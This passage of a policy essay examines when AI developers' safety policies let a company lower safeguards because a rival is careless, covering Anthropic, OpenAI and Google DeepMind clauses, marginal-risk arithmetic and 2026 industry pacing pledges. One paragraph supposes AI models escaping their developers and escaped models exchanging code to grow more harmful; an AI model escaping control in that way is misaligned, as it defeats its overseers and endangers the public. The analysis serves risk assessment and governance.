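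Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery replied in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) that Americans take the ban on attacking civilians more seriously than Sagan and Valentino's survey suggests. Even if Sagan and Valentino are right, their survey measures how willing people are to sacrifice foreign civilians to save their own soldiers. Iran attacked first in every version of the survey and never used a nuclear weapon, so the results can't show how much its attack added to support for the strike, or whether a nuclear attack would have added more.

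### Mistakes in the laboratory

In a laboratory, experimenters can also control the order of events and introduce real mistakes. In the experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, pairs of players repeatedly chose whether to pay 2 units to give the other player a larger benefit of 3 to 8 units, depending on the version. After each round, they had a seven in eight chance of playing another.

The computer reversed each choice with a probability of one in eight, one in sixteen or zero, depending on the version of the game. Players saw each other's actual moves but not the intended ones. At the highest error rate, an average game of eight rounds contained 16 choices and two mistakes, so a player who saw a defection had good reason to wonder whether it was deliberate.

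When the rewards for cooperation were high, most players who had been cooperating did not retaliate after a first defection. Fewer resumed cooperating once they had begun to retaliate. Players' strategies also varied widely, so a player couldn't count on others to overlook a mistake.

As in the wartime record, the players answered some breaches and ignored others. But they had reasons for patience that a government might not share. A single defection cost them a small sum, and they could expect several more rounds to recover it. They had also made no public promises, and they could retaliate at once without building anything.

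### Breaches that leave no second round

No state has had to decide whether to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons of its own. The United States used them in 1945 against a country that had none, and nobody has used them since. Morrow's data on gas are the nearest substitute, but his nine pairs involve a weapon that armies survived and kept using. Most of his other evidence concerns acts that soldiers repeated many times, so each side could see whether the other would stop.

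His data also concern the use of weapons by states already at war, so they offer little guidance on what a government would do in peacetime if a rival secretly developed or deployed a capability both had pledged to withhold. The laboratory players never faced a defection that could end the game, and survey respondents who approve of a hypothetical strike will not have to order one.

The breaches that happened are probably also a biased sample. Morrow lists seventeen cases in which a state began serious violations early in a war although his model predicted that it would not. He judges that in at least eleven, the violator stood to gain even if the other side retaliated. A state with a catastrophic weapon may hold back because its rival could respond, leaving no breach to record. If it attacked anyway, how often armies have answered mistreatment of prisoners in kind would be a poor guide to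 its rival's response.

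## On what conditions may AI developers lower their safeguards because a rival has?

The companies that build the most capable AI models have no record comparable to the earlier gas attacks and weapons tests that governments could learn from, but several have decided in advance how they may respond to a careless competitor. In their safety policies, they promise stricter safeguards as their models become more dangerous. These include filters that stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, and security measures that stop thieves from copying the model. Some of the policies also let a company relax its safeguards because of what a rival has done.

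An AI developer's policy may let it lower its safeguards even when its rival has broken no promise. Suppose A and B are now two AI companies, and only A has promised to block questions about growing dangerous germs. If B releases a model that answers them, A's policy may free A from its promise, just as an outsider's new ships could free a party to the naval treaties of the 1930s. A also made its promise to the public, not to B, and the people A promised to protect have done nothing to lose that protection.

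### What the clauses allowed

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety policies for advanced AI, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a critique written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London. At least six of them took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave the fullest reasons for doing so.

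| Policy | What the rival must do | What the company may do | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Develop AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is likely and imminent | Loosen its own restrictions, where AI would help to stop the rival | Consult government authorities |
| Anthropic, October 2024 and May 2025 | Pass a danger threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so pose a serious risk to the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate |
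| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develop or release a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards against that kind of danger | Confirm the facts rigorously, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share evidence of this |

Anthropic's first clause on lowering its safeguards was for what it called an "extreme emergency". Like Walzer's exception for a state in extreme danger, it depended on the danger, not on a broken promise. The October 2024 clause was much wider. It no longer required the rival to be a bad actor or Anthropic to consult a government first. It also let Anthropic lower its safeguards before the rival had passed a threshold, which is like releasing a state from its pledge because a neighbour has unfinished launch sites.

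OpenAI's condition was harder to meet. A rival had to have already developed or released the dangerous model, and the rival's weak protection against cyberattacks would not have let OpenAI relax its own protection against biological weapons. But OpenAI didn't say how much more protective than the rival it would remain. Neither company's clause mentions restoring the old safeguards if the rival improves, although OpenAI could hardly keep relying on the rival's weak safeguards once the rival had strengthened them.

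Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. According to Williams and colleagues, it removed that line in September but still held that certain measures do much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. It also said it might adjust its security if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. This exception is sensible because closely guarding a model achieves little if a thief can easily get an equally capable one elsewhere.

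### Anthropic's new policy

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic, in its first policy, committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever others do, but says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

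A careless rival doesn't release Anthropic from all its commitments. For example, the company promises to maintain or improve its existing protections on models that could help someone with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons.

Rivals matter most for models that Anthropic's policy calls "highly capable". Roughly, these are models that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that have helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay such models if necessary in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors that have such models, or soon will, can make the same argument, it must match or exceed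 their precautions.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one of several competitors is careless. The new policy also reverses what happens when Anthropic is unsure about its rivals. Before 2026, Anthropic's safeguards stayed in place unless it concluded that a rival's conduct justified lowering them. Now it must delay only if it has good enough evidence about its rivals, which it concedes it will often lack. If it can't tell how careful a rival is, it has made no promise to wait and so, by Grotius's reasoning, has no obligation to be released from.

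Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective problem. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. But the company adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". It gave up its earlier pledge because of what rivals might do, not anything they had done. It also says it made that pledge regardless of whether others took the same precautions, which overlooks the release clause it adopted in 2024.

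The company has made the marginal-risk argument harder to use without disclosure. If it judges the industry's overall risk to be high and relies partly on the argument that its own models add relatively little risk, it must publish a report comparing its capabilities and safeguards with those of its competitors. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, must both approve the report. This gives people other than the chief executive a chance to object, though outside reviewers have no veto.

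Anthropic can also change the policy itself. Its board approves amendments after consulting the trust, and the company does not have to publish them until the day they take effect. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, most with small changes. By comparison, the United States had to give six months' notice before leaving the INF Treaty.

Some people may have relied on the earlier pledge. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. Someone who turned down another job because Anthropic had promised to pause would be in much the same position as an ally that closed its weapons programme because of a neighbour's pledge. Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its policy, which weakens any complaint that person might make but doesn't make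 their reliance unreasonable.

### The argument from marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that one company adds to the risk others have already created. Suppose company B publishes a model that anyone can download and that explains how to grow dangerous germs. Company A's filters may now stop very few terrorists, because terrorists can use B's model instead, but the filters still cost money and block some harmless questions from biologists. Loosening them would seem to add little risk.

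Williams and colleagues explain that to rely on this argument, A must establish three things: that B's model has passed a danger threshold, that B's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering A's own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Companies struggle to establish the first even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. The second is even harder, because companies keep some safeguards confidential and outsiders can't discover all of them by testing the model. For the third, A must decide what counts as a meaningful increase and which of its safeguards it could relax without causing one.

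If A is 80 per cent sure of each of the three steps, given the steps before it, it is only 51 per cent sure of all three. If a needless release does three times as much harm as misplaced restraint, A needs to be 75 per cent sure overall, which requires being about 91 per cent sure of each step. Competitive pressure may also lead A to overrate its own safeguards and underrate B's, so its errors are unlikely to cancel out.

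Even if A has judged B correctly, the risk of deliberate misuse stays constant only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues list three:

- Criminals must know that B's dangerous model exists. If they have heard only of A's better-known model, A's safeguards may still stop them.
- They must be able to switch to B's model easily. A downloadable model may require expensive computers or technical skill that they lack.
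- They must gain nothing by using both models together. If A's model is better at planning and B's at solving laboratory problems, two unguarded models are more dangerous than one.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

The argument is much weaker for accidents, because they increase with the number of people exposed. Suppose an unsafe model gives fatal medical advice to one user in a million. If B has 100 million users, 100 people die. If A then lowers its own safeguards to the same level for 50 million other users, 50 more people die, just as they would have if B had kept its safeguards.

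The risk of loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its developer, may add up in a similar way. Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing such an event and say that a second such model could double the risk. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one model escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent. The second company adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as the 1 point it would add if it were the only one taking the risk.

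If others already create a risk *r* of catastrophe and A's model has an independent risk *s*, A adds (1 − *r*)*s* to the total. Even if rivals had created a 50 per cent risk, A's 1 per cent risk would add half a percentage point. A therefore can't call its contribution small merely because B is reckless. It would need to show that the two risks overlap, for example because both models would fail in the same circumstances. If A and B each posed a 1 per cent risk, the total would be 1.99 per cent if the risks were independent and 1 per cent if they overlapped completely. But Williams and colleagues point out that escaped models might also exchange code or make each other more harmful, in which case the total could exceed 1.99 per cent.

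Small additions to risk can accumulate without any company making an obvious mistake. If ten companies each accept an independent 1 per cent risk, the total risk is about 9.6 per cent. No company would have decided to accept that total, even though each could have considered its own share acceptable.

A race to lower safeguards is also possible. If every company may adjust to the least careful one, that company effectively sets the standard for the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would help somewhat. Suppose B's safeguards rate 4 out of 10 and everyone else's rate 8. With a clause like OpenAI's, the others could drop to 5 but not to 4, and their own cuts wouldn't permit further ones. But if B dropped to 2, they could drop to 3. With Anthropic's 2024 clause, they could have dropped to B's level, or below it if they still judged the added risk to be small.

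Other industries rarely accept a rival's conduct as a reason to lower safeguards. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused his cancer. Each mine's operator could correctly say that he would have fallen ill without the exposure at that mine, yet some courts would hold all five operators liable. An AI company that weakened a safeguard might be in a worse position than the mine operators, because it acknowledged the danger when it adopted the safeguard.

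### If restraint protects nobody

Developers can reply that a costly safeguard is hard to defend if it protects nobody. Once B has let people download its model, it can't recall every copy. If the model is well known, easy to use and as capable as A's, then A may be spending millions to keep terrorists away from something they already have. The money might do more good in vaccine research or in detecting outbreaks.

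This reply succeeds if its factual premises are true, but only for the safeguard that has become useless. Riedener and Schwind's account of promises explains why. If A promised to filter questions about germs to protect the public, and the filter no longer protects anyone, A has lost its reason for that promise but still has its reason to prevent its model from escaping or encouraging suicide.

Anthropic's claim that a lone pause could leave the world less safe is broader, because it doesn't require any safeguard to be useless. A pause might protect some people from Anthropic's own models while letting a less careful company take the lead, and Anthropic could reasonably worry more about the second effect. That would give it a good reason to break its pledge, but the pledge would still bind it. Any company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals, as most probably do, could also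 make this argument.

Restraint can also benefit the company that practices it. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff and prepare a company for future regulation. Amodei says that competitors become more interested in a responsible practice when job candidates cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. If he is right, one company's restraint can also protect people from other companies' models, a benefit that a comparison of existing safeguards would miss.

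### The pledges of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which Amodei said it was taking unilaterally.

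OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to slow down and said his company would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he didn't outline a specific policy.

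Amodei attached no release clause to Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and Outlook India reports no condition in Altman's reply. Neither promise settles what one company may do if the other shuts its evaluators out. Anthropic would have little basis for claiming release, because it made its promise before OpenAI did and asked for nothing in return. OpenAI could argue that it had only meant to match Anthropic. But evaluators at OpenAI help protect the public from OpenAI's models whether or not Anthropic has any, so the main reason for OpenAI's promise would remain even if Anthropic broke its own.

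According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei said evaluators could check whether a company follows the safety practices it claims to follow. If they could also publish enough of their findings, a company would be less likely to misjudge a competitor's safeguards and could more easily prove that a careless competitor had met the conditions of a release clause.

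By November, Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. The blogger thezvi praises both companies' commitments in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but claims that neither is giving evaluators the full access it promised, partly because each wants to protect its intellectual property. But employees don't all see the same things, so "employee-like access" is a loose standard, and neither company could easily show that the other had broken its promise.

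On 30 November Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, much longer than Anthropic was offering to wait by itself, and said the company might lengthen its own wait over time.

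The training delay was a real concession. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said American AI companies were rarely more than a few months apart. However, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, which he acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic's shares, which had started trading eleven days earlier, rose almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, though a single day's price is weak evidence of the delay's eventual cost.

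Anthropic tied any extension of the delay to its own progress on safety and security, not to what competitors did. The reported terms don't allow it to resume early if OpenAI moves ahead. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He didn't make that conditional on rivals stopping too, although he rejected a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

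Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement a few hours after Amodei's essay. UA.News reports that they proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. This was a proposal for the industry and didn't bind OpenAI to follow the limits alone, so Anthropic's delay was not part of a mutual commitment.

Williams and colleagues describe no case in which a company had invoked a rival-conduct clause by October 2025. In July 2026, Anthropic said that the situation it feared had not arisen, which suggests that it had not needed to invoke one. A company can also avoid invoking a clause by rewriting its policy, as Anthropic did in February.

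Anthropic may soon have a chance to clarify its conditions. It plans to produce a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If the company thinks a rival's faster progress should end a delay like the current one, it could say so in the framework, before such progress can serve as an excuse.
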